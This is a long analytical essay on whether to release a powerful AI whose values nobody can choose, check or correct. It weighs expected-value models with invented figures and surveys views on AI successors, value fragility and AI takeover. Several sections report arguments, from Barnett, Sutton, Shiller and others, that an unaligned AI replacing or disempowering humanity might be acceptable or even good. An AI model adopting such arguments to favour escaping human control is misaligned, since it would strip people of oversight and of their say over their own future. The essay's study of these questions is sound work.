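# Whether to create a powerful AI whose values cannot be chosen or checked

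## The choice and what changes when an AI cannot be steered

An unsteerable AI is a powerful artificial intelligence whose values nobody can choose, find out or correct. Its values are whatever it ends up trying to bring about, whether or not anyone intended it. Most writing on AI safety is about how to make an aligned AI, one that tries to do what the people it serves want. The problem of the unsteerable AI is what to do if this work has failed. Engineers can build the AI, but chance determines its values, and somebody has to decide whether to release it or create no such AI at all.

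"Release" means letting the AI act with enough power to shape the future irreversibly. A chatbot that its owner can switch off tomorrow has not been released in this sense. There may be no single moment of release, and Bostrom (2026) grants in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that very capable AI may arrive through many small advances and deployments. He still models a single launch because he thinks the structure of the choice carries over to messier cases. The same simplification is useful here.

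### Setting, checking and correcting

Developers can influence what a powerful AI does in three ways. They can set its values before release through design or training, check before release which values it has, and correct its values after release once its conduct reveals a fault. Steering covers setting and correcting. Checking is a separate ability, since developers might be able to identify an AI's values without being able to change them, or the reverse.

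Developers currently rely on all of these together because no single one is reliable. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes the character the AI company wants its Claude models to have, says that a bad specification of values or a bad training method can leave a model with flawed values, and that the model itself may not know. If a model can be mistaken about its own values, even a sincere answer to the question "what do you want?" is weak evidence of what its values are. Anthropic therefore wants humans to remain able to identify harmful values and correct them before they spread.

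The developer of an unsteerable AI cannot set its values, check them, or correct them later. Losing one of these abilities is much less serious than losing all three. A developer who cannot set values but can check them can build many AIs and discard those that fail, and even a mediocre check helps. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that ten designs in a hundred are good, and that a test passes nine of those ten but also nine of the ninety bad ones. A design that passes then has a 50% chance of being good, up from 10%. A test that every design passes leaves the chance at 10%. A developer who can neither set nor check values, but can correct them, can release the AI and repair it, provided it does not prevent the repair or do lasting harm first.

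### A scale for comparing futures

To compare a lottery over characters with the alternative, we can use a scale on which a future with an aligned AI is worth 1 and an empty universe is worth 0. The gambles a person would accept determine the value of every other future. If she is indifferent between getting some future for certain and a gamble with a 25% chance of the aligned-AI future and a 75% chance of the empty universe, that future is worth 0.25 to her. This method follows Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia*, an essay on how good the long-run future could be. In that essay, a near-best future is more than twice as good as another future if a 50–50 gamble between the near-best future and near-term extinction is better than getting the other future for certain.

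Futures worse than emptiness get negative numbers in the same way. If someone thinks a gamble with a 50% chance of the aligned-AI future and a 50% chance of a future full of torment is exactly as good as emptiness, she values the torment at −1. If she would accept the gamble only when the chance of the aligned-AI future is at least 90%, she values the torment at −9.

Now let $p_i$ be the probability that the AI turns out to have character $i$, let $v_i$ be the value of the future which an AI of that character would make, and let $b$ be the value of the baseline, that is, of what happens if nobody creates the AI. Release is better if

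$$\sum_i p_i v_i > b.$$

This is an ordinary expected-value comparison, but people often overlook that values derived from gambles already include the person's attitude to risk. A cautious person should therefore not lower the total again because the choice is risky.

The scale has limits. Forethought points out that some reasonable moral views don't allow quantitative comparisons of value. A future could also score above 1, because people may want things that are far from ideal, and an aligned AI would help them get what they want. Forethought argues that even a rich society in which nearly everyone gets what they want might miss most of the achievable value, for example by mistreating digital minds. The same essay mentions suffering-focused outlooks on which spreading to other star systems might be a catastrophe under any arrangement. Someone who holds such an outlook could rank the aligned-AI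 future below the empty universe.

Futures in which an AI takes over may differ in value, so they should not all be scored 0. *Introducing Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025) describes a prevailing approach to improving the future that aims to avoid "roughly zero-value futures", and it lists both human extinction and takeover by misaligned AI as examples. This grouping may be fine as a rough guide for people who can still prevent both. In the forced choice, however, a takeover and an empty universe may be the only two options, and scoring both 0 would treat them as equal before they had been compared. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* distinguishes the two, arguing that a takeover need not kill everyone, though it would disempower humanity and would probably make the future much less good. "Much less good" could mean 0.3, 0.01 or a negative number, and much of the dispute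 about unsteerable AI is over which of these is closest.

### Three baselines

The verdict depends just as much on $b$, and people who argue about release do not always have the same baseline in mind.

Humanity could continue without advanced AI. Bostrom argues that this path is not safe, because about 170,000 people die every day and he expects the background risk to humanity's survival to grow as other powerful technologies arrive. Still, this path could be very valuable. If humanity survives, it may have a very long future and may eventually learn to build an AI it can steer.

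If humanity is instead about to die out anyway, say from a catastrophe that nobody can stop, then $b$ is close to 0, apart from whatever the remaining years are worth. This assumes that the universe would stay empty. If other intelligent life would later have used the same galaxies, leaving them alone has some value, which an expanding AI could destroy.

Someone else may release a powerful AI regardless, in which case having none is not an option. Anthropic justifies its own work with a similar argument, that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to leave it to others. This assumes that careful developers can influence how the AI turns out. If nobody can steer or check the AI's values, a careful laboratory and a careless one using the same methods have the same chance of producing an AI with good values, which removes most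 of the reason for wanting the careful one to go first.

An example with invented figures shows how much the baselines can differ. Suppose an unsteerable AI has a 10% chance of making a future worth 0.8, an 80% chance of making one worth nothing, and a 10% chance of making one worth −0.2. The expected value is 0.08 + 0 − 0.02 = 0.06.

| What happens if this AI is not released | Value of that baseline | Releasing the AI, at 0.06, is |
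|---|---|---|
| Humanity continues without advanced AI | 0.5 | much worse |
| Humanity soon dies out | 0 | slightly better |
| A rival releases an AI from the same lottery | 0.06 | no different |

The AI is the same in every row, so someone who calls its release reckless and someone who calls it a last hope may disagree only about which row they are in. The result in the middle row also depends heavily on the value given to the bad future. If that value is −2 rather than −0.2, the sum falls to −0.12, and even a dying humanity would do better to leave the universe empty than to release the AI.

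### What the loss of steering takes out of the sum

In the usual debate about AI risk, people can change the probabilities $p_i$. Vinding, in *Thoughts on AI pause*, takes the primary motivation for a pause in AI development to be that safety work lags far behind AI capabilities and needs time to catch up. That motivation does not apply to an unsteerable AI, because no amount of safety work changes the probabilities, so waiting leaves the lottery unchanged.

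Bostrom has a model in which people trade the deaths that occur during a delay against the safety gained from it, and it behaves in an instructive way as safety progress dries up. Intermediate-to-slow progress produces the longest optimal delays. When progress is slower still, waiting buys so little that launching sooner is better, except where the initial risk is extremely high and safety improvements are negligible, in which case the model's recommendation is never to launch. So the question of how long to wait for safety hardens into a choice between now and never. (Bostrom counts only the interests of people alive today, and his thresholds depend on that.)

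A developer who cannot check AIs' values also cannot select the best of many designs. The size of this loss depends on how much the designs vary, and a toy model from Forethought gives a rough sense of it. The model treats the value of a future as the product of five independent factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The average factor is 0.5, but the average product is only about 0.03, because a single low factor makes the whole product low. Three in four futures fall below 0.034, while one in a thousand reaches about 0.48. Forethought uses the model for futures in general. If the characters of AIs were distributed similarly, a developer who could check a thousand designs and keep the best could expect a value near 0.5, while one who picked a design without checking could expect about 0.03. The model includes no futures worse than an empty one, so it probably understates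 how much harm an unchecked choice could do.

The inability to undo a mistake may matter most of all. Suppose people could release the AI, see what it is like, and return to the baseline at no cost if they preferred it. They would then keep the AI only where $v_i$ exceeds $b$, and release would be worth

$$\sum_i p_i \max(v_i, b).$$

In the invented lottery, suppose that humanity without the AI continues at 0.5. Releasing the AI with the power to reverse the release is worth 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.53, which is better than not releasing it. Releasing it without that power is worth only 0.06. The odds and the possible characters are the same in both calculations, so the power to reverse the release is what changes the decision. A perfect check before release would also give 0.53, since people would then release the AI only if it was good. Either ability, if perfect, makes the other unnecessary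 for this purpose. Real correction would be worth less than the formula suggests, because a bad AI might do lasting damage before anyone intervened.

Option value is the worth of keeping a choice open until more is known. Releasing an unsteerable AI gives up all of this value, while holding back preserves it, at least if humanity is going to continue. Waiting can be useful even if nobody can ever learn what this particular AI is like, because people could still learn about the lottery itself, change their minds about how much some strange future would be worth, or discover that steering was possible after all. If humanity is about to die out, there is no time for any of that, so holding back has almost no option value.

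Three things still matter to the choice when an AI cannot be steered. The first is how likely the AI is to have each possible character, which need not match a random draw from all conceivable minds. An AI trained on human writing and an AI bred in a simulated evolution would presumably have different odds, even if nobody could aim either process at a chosen result. The second is how things would go without the AI, which people can still improve, for example by making pandemics or wars less dangerous. The third is the release date, because it affects who is alive when the AI arrives even when it has no effect on what the AI is like.

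### An unsteered AI is not necessarily a bad one

Alignment is a relation between an AI and the people it serves, and it doesn't guarantee that the AI does good. An aligned AI that served cruel people would do cruel things. It is also possible that an AI that takes no orders might happen to care about the right things. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano calls such an AI a "good successor" if he would rather put it in control than accept a gamble with a 10% chance of extinction and a 90% chance of aligned AI. An unsteered AI could also turn out aligned by luck, which would give its future a value of 1.

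Any estimate of how likely an unsteered AI is to turn out good by luck has to rest on some view about how minds acquire values. Not knowing whether the AI is good or bad does not make the chance one half, because the same reasoning gives one third if the possible characters are divided into good, indifferent and malicious. One influential view is the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. If it is true, intelligence by itself gives little assurance of goodness, but the thesis leaves open which goals a given way of building AI tends to produce.

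### Whose lives count

The values $v_i$ depend on which beings are moral patients, meaning beings whose welfare matters for its own sake. People are moral patients, many would include at least some animals, and AIs might be moral patients too. Anthropic says it is uncertain whether its Claude models have some kind of consciousness or moral status. Bradley and Saad (2024), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, distinguish two dangers in AI development: creating unaligned systems that threaten humanity, and mistreating systems that merit moral consideration. The moral status of AIs can change the answer to the forced choice, because an unsteered AI may fill the universe with more of its kind. The result could be wonderful or horrible if those AIs have welfare, but may be worth little more than an empty universe if they have none. The essay *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*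 warns against assuming without proof that aligned AIs are more likely to be conscious than unaligned ones. Being a moral patient also doesn't imply having good values, so an AI that can suffer could deserve consideration and still want terrible things.

The impersonal view judges outcomes by all the lives in them, including lives that exist only because of the choice. If an AI displaced humanity and then created vast numbers of happy minds, their happiness would count in favour of release. How much depends on the version of the view. The total view adds up all welfare, so a large enough number of happy lives can make a future very good. A critical-level view counts a life as an improvement only if its welfare exceeds some threshold, and Forethought observes that on such a view a future of happy but very short-lived beings might even have negative value. Two people who share the impersonal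 view and agree on what an unsteered AI would do can therefore still disagree about whether the resulting future has positive or negative value.

On the person-affecting view, what matters is how an outcome affects people who exist whatever we choose. Bostrom adopts this view in his paper and leaves the impersonal one for later work. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, finds that very uncharacteristic of him, since Bostrom's earlier writing did much to make the enormous populations of the far future central to the subject. The two views differ most over an AI that kills everyone and then fills the galaxies with happy minds. The total version of the impersonal view might rank that future close to the aligned one, or above it. On the person-affecting view it is no better than extinction, because everyone who existed regardless of the choice is dead. On a strict reading, the AI does not count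 either, since it exists only because somebody chose to create it.

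## The view that unsteered minds are worth creating for their own sake

On the total view, a happy mind adds the same value to the world whoever made it. If AIs replaced humanity and their lives went well, a total utilitarian would have no obvious reason to object. The AI researcher Matthew Barnett used this idea in a 2024 argument about how much technical alignment work is worth. He wasn't proposing that anyone release an AI with unknown values, but if an unaligned AI would make about as good a future as an aligned one, it is hard to see why a total utilitarian should refuse to release it.

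### From impartiality to an AI civilisation

Bostrom argued that utilitarians should put reducing existential risk above everything else, because the far future could hold so many people. Barnett thinks that people who apply this reasoning to AI confuse the end of civilisation with its replacement by another. If an asteroid killed everyone, nobody would be left to settle the galaxies, but an AI that killed everyone would probably settle them itself. For a total utilitarian, the loss from an AI takeover is therefore the difference in value between a human civilisation and an AI civilisation, which could be large, small or negative.

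Utilitarianism gives human preferences no special weight. On the hedonistic version, a being matters if it is conscious, and on the preference version, it matters if it has preferences. Barnett expects AIs to satisfy their own preferences whether or not these match ours, so making them match doesn't obviously add any value. He admits that alignment could still add value if it made the future more likely to contain beings whose welfare counts, either because aligned AIs are more likely to be conscious or because they are more likely to create other conscious beings.

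He doubts that aligned AIs are more likely to be conscious. Octopuses and humans are both widely believed to be conscious, although their last common ancestor was a primitive flatworm more than 530 million years ago. If consciousness evolved separately in such different brains, it is probably not a rare accident. Most theories of consciousness also don't require biology. Global workspace theory, for example, ties consciousness to how a mind shares information among specialised processes, and an AI could have that structure whatever its goals.

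Strange goals don't rule out happiness either. The usual example of a worthless AI is the paperclip maximiser, which turns everything it can reach into paperclips. Barnett replies that a civilisation of such AIs could take conscious satisfaction in each new paperclip. He finds a person's desire for a luxury watch no more worthy in itself than an AI's desire for a paperclip. Both the person and the AI may be glad to get what they wanted.

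Barnett thinks humans care so little about creating other conscious beings that an unsteered AI would not have to do much to match them. Few humans are total utilitarians. Apart from wanting children, which is becoming less common, people rarely express any wish to add conscious beings to the universe. When they create them in large numbers, they usually have another purpose, such as raising animals for meat. Many people want to leave nature alone, even where a utilitarian would rather fill the land with data centres running happy minds. No country that he knows of has responded to falling birth rates with the drastic measures a strict total utilitarian might recommend. Elsewhere, Barnett cites figures from 2019 that put gifts and charity at only about 3% of the median American household's spending.

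He concludes that people with aligned AIs would mostly use them to get richer. Whether those AIs were conscious would depend largely on whether conscious workers were cheaper to run, and an economy of unaligned AIs would face the same cost pressures. An aligned future might even contain less total welfare, if it held a few very rich humans while an unaligned one held an enormous number of less rich AIs.

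Barnett finds only weak reasons to believe that aligned AIs would make a universe full of happy beings more likely, so he concludes that the value of alignment work on total utilitarian grounds is very uncertain and plausibly about neutral. When a critic pressed him, he put the chance that alignment work is harmful on those grounds above 30%, and maybe above 40%. He also considers two other moral views, one that values the survival of the human species and one that values the people alive now. He finds alignment work clearly valuable on both, because AIs that share human preferences would want to keep humans alive. He supports useful alignment work, mainly for the sake of existing people.

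On the scale used here, "about neutral" means the future made by an unaligned AI is worth about 1. A total utilitarian who was sure of this would release the AI rather than let humanity continue without advanced AI, which is worth 0.5, and would certainly prefer the AI's future to an empty universe.

Barnett's AI differs from an unsteerable one, though. He later explained that by "unaligned" he meant an AI that doesn't share its makers' or users' preferences exactly, in a world where companies still train their models to behave acceptably. He compared such AIs to employees, who don't share all of their employer's aims but are mostly docile anyway. He also expects training on human writing to pass on human moral concepts, which is a separate dispute. One critic said this sounded like a world in which alignment had gone fairly well. Developers who can neither set nor check an AI's values can't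 count on getting a docile one, so Barnett's argument applies to the forced choice only as far as the consciousness and low-bar claims hold for much stranger minds.

### Successors with conditions attached

Barnett's argument is about what would be lost if AIs replaced us. Some other writers welcome AI successors, but most of them are thinking of an AI that somebody has designed or judged, so they would not necessarily favour releasing an unsteered one.

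The philosopher Derek Shiller, in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, argues that humanity should arrange its own extinction once it can create artificial beings with significantly better lives. He relies on the principle that we should greatly improve the well-being of future generations if we can do so with comparatively little sacrifice, even if doing so changes who comes to exist. In support, he points out that most people think it would be wrong to enrich ourselves by wrecking the climate, even though many of the future people who suffered from it would never have existed otherwise. If we have a reason not to make the future worse for whoever lives in it, he sees no good way to deny that we have a reason to make it better.

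He then argues that human lives are far from the best possible. We age and fall ill, we want things we can't have, and we are cruel to each other. Artificial beings could be free of these faults and could need fewer resources, so the same land and energy would support better lives. He proposes replacing humans over generations or letting the population gradually dwindle, and says his thesis doesn't justify forcing the change on people who object. He leaves open whether replacing ourselves is an obligation or only the decent thing to do.

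Shiller's conclusion depends on the assumption that we can give artificial minds whatever morally relevant traits we like and can fairly easily leave out our vices. He uses the same assumption to answer objections. He responds to the claim that struggle and imperfection give life meaning by saying that we could design beings with the ideal amount of imperfection. He also argues that designed beings could be more varied than humans, in reply to those who value humanity as part of the world's diversity. If nobody can choose the traits, these answers fail, and so does the argument for expecting better lives. His thesis does not support releasing an unsteerable AI, and the rule against force would exclude any AI that might take over against people's wishes.

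John Danaher argues in *Why we should create artificial offspring* that creating such offspring could make our own lives more meaningful, partly because human-like lives would then continue after our deaths. The offspring he describes mix human and non-human qualities. An unsteered AI could be a mind of that sort, but its makers could not know whether they had left any human-like lives behind.

Daniel Faggella calls the AI he hopes will come after humanity a "worthy successor". In *Building an AGI to Play the Longest Games*, he describes his interview series on the subject as being about the posthuman intelligences that "deserve to steer the future beyond humanity". If some of them deserve to, others presumably don't, and someone has to tell them apart before handing over control. An unsteerable AI might be worthy, but nobody could establish that it was, so Faggella's standard does not justify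 releasing it.

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, which is the training of machines by reward, comes closer to welcoming whatever arrives. In September 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that succession to AI, or to humans whom AI has augmented, is inevitable. He gave four reasons:

- no government or organisation speaks for humanity as a whole, so there is no consensus about how to run the world;
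- researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works;
- they won't stop at the human level;
- over time, the most intelligent beings around will gain resources and power.

Sutton described the arrival of designed beings as one of the great stages of the universe, after the appearance of stars, planets and life, and encouraged people to feel proud of it. He thinks it is up to us whether we count AIs as our offspring. In *The future of AI*, Sutton (2026) kept to this view and urged people to embrace AI with courage and pride and to avoid centralised control based on fear.

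If all four of Sutton's premises are true, somebody will build a powerful AI. It doesn't follow that the AI will be good, and Sutton told Patel that the outcomes could be good or bad. In the forced choice, inevitability means that a rival will build a powerful AI if the chooser doesn't. That gives the chooser no reason to go first if both AIs come from the same lottery.

Two of Sutton's other views are hard to reconcile with creating an unsteerable AI. He wants change to be voluntary, and people who dread an AI that nobody has checked are unlikely to volunteer for it. He also considers designed intelligence an advance because we understand what we have made and can change it, whereas we can produce children without understanding how their minds work. An unsteerable AI would be more like a child in this respect. Still, Sutton names no test that a successor must pass, and he doubts that there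 are universal values on which to base one.

Hugo de Garis goes further in *The Artilect War* (2005). He predicts a war over "artilects", his name for artificial intellects vastly more capable than humans. "Terrans" want to stop anyone building them, while "Cosmists" would build them even if they might exterminate humanity. De Garis is torn but leans towards the Cosmists, who come closer than any of these writers to accepting any successor at all. But they value the grandeur of a godlike intelligence rather than welfare. On the total view, such an intelligence would add no value if it felt nothing and created nobody who did.

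Hardly anyone on this side of the debate has argued directly for releasing an AI whose values nobody could choose or check. Anyone making that argument must rely mostly on Barnett's appeal to impartiality and on the claim that humanity has never controlled its successors.

### Descendants whom nobody steered

The economist Robin Hanson has made that claim for years. People in the past had little say over the values of their distant descendants, and many of them would be appalled by ours. If this pattern continues, our distant descendants will have values that would appal us, even if they are all human. Hanson suspects that much of the fear of AI is fear of this kind of change, which people notice only when machines are the ones changing. Faggella gave his interview with Sutton a title that makes a similar point, *Humanity Never Had Control in the First Place*.

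Barnett raised the same problem with a critic who thought it wild to trust unaligned AIs with utilitarian values. Utilitarianism barely existed as a cultural movement 500 or 1,000 years ago, so human values can evidently change a lot in that time. Barnett suggested that if value drift is so dangerous, we should worry almost as much about drift in our grandchildren's values.

The critic replied that the next generations will share far more with him than an unaligned AI will. A human descendant inherits a human body and brain, feels pleasure and pain, and usually has some empathy. Culture builds on these traits and can change what people do with them. He was fairly relaxed about genetically engineered humans and people whose minds run on computers, because he expected their values to stay close to ours. He worried more about a conscious alien species arriving through a portal, and most about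 an unaligned superintelligence.

I think this reply to Hanson is right as far as it goes, because we can have good evidence about where a process leads without controlling it. Parents don't choose a child's values in detail, but they have seen many children grow up, whereas nobody has seen a powerful unsteered AI run a civilisation. Generations also overlap, so the old can argue with the young and the young can undo the mistakes of the old, but an unsteerable AI is released only once. Hanson is still right that we have poor control over the human future too. How a continuing humanity would turn out is uncertain, so a total utilitarian shouldn't value that future as if our present values would last forever.

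Barnett uses the term "human species preservationism" for the view that the survival of our species matters over and above the lives and preferences of the people in it. He calls it speciesist because it discriminates by species and because, on this view, an unaligned AI civilisation could not have equal value even in principle. Shiller similarly compares our attachment to humanity with biases in favour of one's own sex or race.

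The charge of speciesism is fair against someone who would still prefer humans after learning that the AIs would have better lives and treat everyone better, but not against someone who prefers human control because she expects humans to make a better future. The critic in Barnett's discussion said he would also dread a future human generation that glorified war and thought it a duty to enslave its enemies. Patel made the same point to Sutton with the example of the Nazis. They were human, but nobody should want to hand them power. People who would judge a human successor by its values aren't being speciesist when they judge an AI the same way. Barnett suspects that many of them start from a strong intuition that moral value comes from within the human species. He may be right about some of them, but their argument can be sound even if that intuition led them to it.

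### Value made on purpose

The strongest replies to Barnett are about what the AIs would do with the universe, not whether they would be conscious. Another critic, who works on preventing AI takeover, thinks that nearly all the value in a good future would come from somebody trying to create it. Computers deliberately used to run excellent lives could hold far more welfare than the same computers doing ordinary work, even if the AIs doing that work were conscious and content. If that is right, the value of the future depends mostly on how much of the universe goes to someone who wants to fill it with good lives, and hardly at all on the number of happy workers or the enjoyment of a few billion consumers.

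Humans might do better on that question than their current spending suggests. Some will live much longer, become much more intelligent and reflect on what they want. The critic gives an example in which 10% of people, weighted by their resources, come to care about creating value on a large scale while the other 90% compete for status. The status-seekers bid against each other for land on Earth or the best-looking stars and care little about raw computing power, so the 10% can buy most of it cheaply. A small altruistic minority could then determine what happens in most of the universe. Barnett's household budgets are weak evidence about such a future, because they come from people who spend much of their income on housing.

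Barnett answered that if an AI selfishly gives itself an intensely good experience, a utilitarian should value it as highly as one that somebody else provides out of kindness. The critic agreed that the motive doesn't affect the value of each experience but thought it greatly affects how many there are. About ten billion humans pleasing themselves will create far fewer good lives than a project that aims to create as many as it can.

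AIs could have such a project, but their being conscious gives little reason to expect it. The critic thinks current training methods probably produce AIs that care about certain outcomes in the world and not about their own experiences. An AI like that could be conscious and still fill the galaxies with machinery that feels nothing. Even an AI that wanted to create good experiences might disagree with the critic about which ones are good. He guesses that its efforts could easily be worth a hundredth as much, by his values, for the same computing power.

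The critic who doubted that AIs would be utilitarians offered a small model of why a random change of values looks bad to whoever holds the current ones. Imagine a million possible sets of values, all of which use human moral concepts. Humanity holds 1,000 of them, including yours, and an aligned AI gives each of these equal weight, so yours gets 1/1,000. An unaligned AI holds some number $S$ of sets drawn at random from the million. The chance that yours is among them is $S/1{,}000{,}000$, and if it is, it gets a weight of $1/S$. Its expected weight is

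$$\frac{S}{1{,}000{,}000}\times\frac{1}{S}=\frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000},$$

which is a thousand times less than under the aligned AI, whatever $S$ is.

Barnett objected that the model treats utilitarian values as much more fragile than he thinks they are. Creating lots of good experiences is a simple idea, and many kinds of mind might arrive at it. The model can accommodate this. Suppose (my variation, again with invented numbers) that 1,000 of the million sets are close enough to yours that you would be happy with any of them. The unaligned AI then gives them an expected weight of 1/1,000. Humanity's 1,000 sets include yours and, if the rest are drawn at random, about one more that is close to it, for a weight of about 2/1,000. Humanity's advantage falls from a thousandfold to about twofold. A total utilitarian's loss from leaving values to chance therefore depends on how common roughly utilitarian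 values are among the minds the process could produce.

The critic expects utilitarians to be rarer among AIs than among humans. He thinks humans become utilitarians partly because they feel pleasure and pain and have empathy, which an AI may lack. Evolution had to fit learning and thinking into the same brain, and pain may be part of how it did so. In AI training, a separate procedure usually adjusts the network according to its score. The network doesn't receive that score as an input, so pain may serve no purpose. The critic put the chance of something like this at around 20% but said the number was made up. Barnett conceded some weak reasons to expect humans to be more utilitarian than unaligned AIs, but he didn't think they were strong enough to justify so large a decision.

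The critic who stressed deliberate value also gave rough numbers. He guessed that, compared with a future that follows his own considered values, control by other humans would lose a factor of 5 to 20 in value, and control by unaligned AIs a factor of 20 to 100. If we match the low ends and the high ends of these ranges, an unaligned AI's future is worth between a fifth and a quarter of a human-controlled one. If we also treat the human-controlled future as the aligned-AI future, the unaligned AI is at 0.2 to 0.25 on the scale, while Barnett's neutrality would put it at about 1. Both values are above 0, so if humanity were about to die out anyway, both men's figures would favour release over an empty universe. This assumes that the AI resembles the ones they had in mind, and it subtracts nothing for futures worse than emptiness.

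They would disagree about a humanity that could continue at, say, 0.5. An undecided total utilitarian could split her confidence between Barnett's value of 1 and the critic's lower figure of 0.2. Release then beats 0.5 only if her confidence $q$ in Barnett satisfies

$$q \times 1 + (1-q)\times 0.2 > 0.5,$$

which means $q$ has to be more than 37.5%. That isn't absurdly high, so someone can find Barnett's argument less likely than not to be right and still get a recommendation to release.

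This sum leaves out option value. One commenter said that total utilitarians should keep humanity in control because humanity can still create AIs with inhuman values later, if it turns out that they would live wonderful lives. Barnett answered that delay isn't neutral, because the current generation will die and be replaced either way, and that this way of counting options arbitrarily favours human values. Someone else pointed out that the option is worth having only if the humans who eventually use it choose well, so keeping humans in charge preserves very little if they would spend everything on themselves.

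I find Barnett's answer weak when the successor is an unsteerable AI. A total utilitarian can value the option without thinking that humans are special. She needs only some chance that later people will know more about which minds live well and will act on it. The takeover critic thought that, even on Barnett's pessimistic view of how people spend their money, utilitarians could do better than leave the future to an arbitrary AI. They could campaign for humanity to give most of its resources to a carefully built successor with moral views that nearly everyone finds reasonable. That plan would answer the complaint that humans waste the universe, and it would satisfy Shiller and perhaps Faggella. But it requires someone to steer the successor, so humanity could carry it out only if it had held back and later learned how to steer one.

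## The view that an unsteered AI would leave the universe empty or full of suffering

On Barnett's argument, the future of an unaligned AI is worth about 1, and even at his critic's figure of 0.2 it would be much better than an empty universe. Many people who write about AI risk would give a lower figure. Some expect an unsteered AI to turn the galaxies into something worthless, which puts its future at about 0. Others fear that it would cause suffering on an enormous scale, which could put its future far below 0. Both groups would refuse to release the AI if humanity could continue without it. If humanity is dying out anyway, they may disagree, because a worthless future is no worse than an empty universe, but a future full of suffering is.

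### Why losing one value may cost nearly everything

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first to write at length about the dangers of superintelligent AI, argued in *Value is Fragile* (2009) that a future will contain almost nothing of worth unless the minds that shape it inherit human morals in detail. He would be happy with a galactic civilisation even if its members weren't human and enjoyed things he can't begin to understand. But he thinks such a civilisation will come about only if somebody wants it, and that minds that don't inherit those morals would very probably make something dull.

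Yudkowsky imagines minds that have nearly all human values but lack one. A mind without boredom might find a single excellent experience and replay it forever. Another mind might want the feeling of making a discovery or helping a friend but not care whether it had really done so, and spend eternity enjoying achievements that never happened. A mind that placed no value on experience could make real discoveries with nobody there to enjoy them, though Yudkowsky says he isn't sure this last case is possible. *Complexity of value*, an encyclopedia entry on the subject, compares the problem to dialling nine digits of a ten-digit phone number correctly, which doesn't connect you to someone 90% similar to your friend.

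Value is fragile in this way if its ingredients multiply, as they do in Forethought's toy model. If value is instead the average of its ingredients, a future with nine of ten is still worth 90% as much as one with all ten. Yudkowsky claims only that there is more than one ingredient whose loss would ruin everything, not that every ingredient is essential. He names sympathy, boredom and consciousness in *In Praise of Boredom*, and says that losing any one of them would remove most of the future's expected value. He adds that if an alien species had evolved just these few traits, we might want to be friends with it.

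That short list makes value look less fragile than the general claim does. Suppose, as an invented example, that an unsteered AI has a 20% chance of having each of the three traits. If the chances are independent, it has only a 0.8% chance of having all three. If the traits tend to occur together, as they might in an AI trained on human writing, that chance could be nearly 20%.

A total utilitarian who cares only about pleasure can shorten the list further. On her view, a universe that replays one blissful experience forever may be close to the best possible. She still needs the AI to create conscious minds and make their experiences pleasant, but not to value variety or truth. Someone who thinks a good life also requires knowledge and real friendship would find much of what matters missing from that universe. So two people who expect an AI to do exactly the same things can still disagree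 about releasing it, because they disagree about what makes a life good.

One objection to Yudkowsky is that boredom evolved because it is useful, so minds without it would lose out to minds that have it. He replies that an efficient agent would try new things only for as long as this helped it find better options, then spend most of its time on the best one it had found. It wouldn't need the human taste for novelty for its own sake. One critic objects that this doesn't show that creatures that never get bored would survive competition with creatures that do. This objection has some force if many AIs are competing, but a single AI that has already taken over has no competitors.

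The argument also assumes that the AI will pursue its goals to an extreme. People whose values differ slightly from their neighbours' can usually live beside them without disaster, partly because nobody has the power to remake the whole neighbourhood to suit themselves. An agent with that kind of power could do much more damage with a slightly wrong goal. Several AIs sharing power might restrain each other, but one writer who has examined fragility closely says he hasn't yet seen a strong reason to think this would help much.

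### Strange minds and empty ones

In *Cosmopolitan values don't come free* (2023), Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, argues against people who look forward to strange successors to humanity. A cosmopolitan wants many kinds of mind to flourish, including minds very unlike ours. Soares wants this too, but he argues that the wish is a value some humans have, and that an AI won't necessarily share it.

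In an earlier essay, Soares imagines ant-like aliens preparing to wipe out a gentler species on a planet they control. A cosmopolitan would care about both species and try to protect the victims, but the ants wouldn't. Being indifferent between a universe run by cosmopolitans and one run by these ants would be an odd kind of tolerance.

In that 2022 essay, Soares also estimates how good different futures would be, sorting them into seven grades, from one that realises at least 95% of the possible value down to one about as bad as physics allows. According to a summary of his estimates published the next year, he sees a 90% chance that a superintelligent AI with the wrong values would leave a universe largely without conscious experience, and a 10% chance of a net positive outcome. One reader of the essay was surprised by this confidence and offered estimates that included far more suffering.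 Soares also gave odds for a humanity that never builds superintelligence and never meets a stronger alien power. The table merges his seven grades into three.

| Type of future | Misaligned AI, Soares | Misaligned AI, his reader | Humans without superintelligence, Soares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Much conscious life, no worse than an empty universe | 10% | 10% | 92% |
| Little or no conscious life | 90% | 60% | 7% |
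| Worse than an empty universe | about 0% | 30% | 1% |

Soares warns that his numbers are rough and unstable. Taken at face value, they imply that releasing the AI is slightly better than leaving the universe empty forever, because they include some chance of a good outcome and almost none of a terrible one. On his reader's figures, an empty universe is better unless the conscious futures in the top row are at least three times as good as the dystopias are bad. That seems unlikely, since the reader puts the whole 10% in a grade that Soares defines as worse than a universe filled with typical, fairly happy human lives.

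Soares puts the chance at about 90% that, out of hundreds of unrelated superintelligent AIs, fewer than 1% would be conscious. This estimate reflects his view that human consciousness is largely an accident of our evolutionary history and that steering the world doesn't require it. As an example, he imagines a machine that performs a random series of actions and resets time whenever the result isn't full of paperclips. The machine would look like a brilliant planner from outside because only successful histories would remain, but it does no thinking and need not feel anything.

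Barnett notes that octopuses seem to have evolved consciousness separately from us, but this would not settle the matter for Soares. He expects evolved aliens to be conscious more often than AIs, because evolution selected animals for leaving descendants, while developers train AIs to perform tasks. The time machine example shows that a system could be powerful without being conscious, but not that the AIs people actually build will be like that, and those AIs, unlike the time machine, think and learn. Soares's 90% is a guess about how minds work, and he offers only fragments of the theory behind it.

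Christiano thought that Soares had misunderstood the people he was arguing with. In Christiano's summary, Hanson and Sutton think the paperclip example is persuasive only because it assumes that whatever AIs make will be sterile and uninteresting. Fragility is a reason to assume this, but someone who doubts fragility can fairly ask for another reason.

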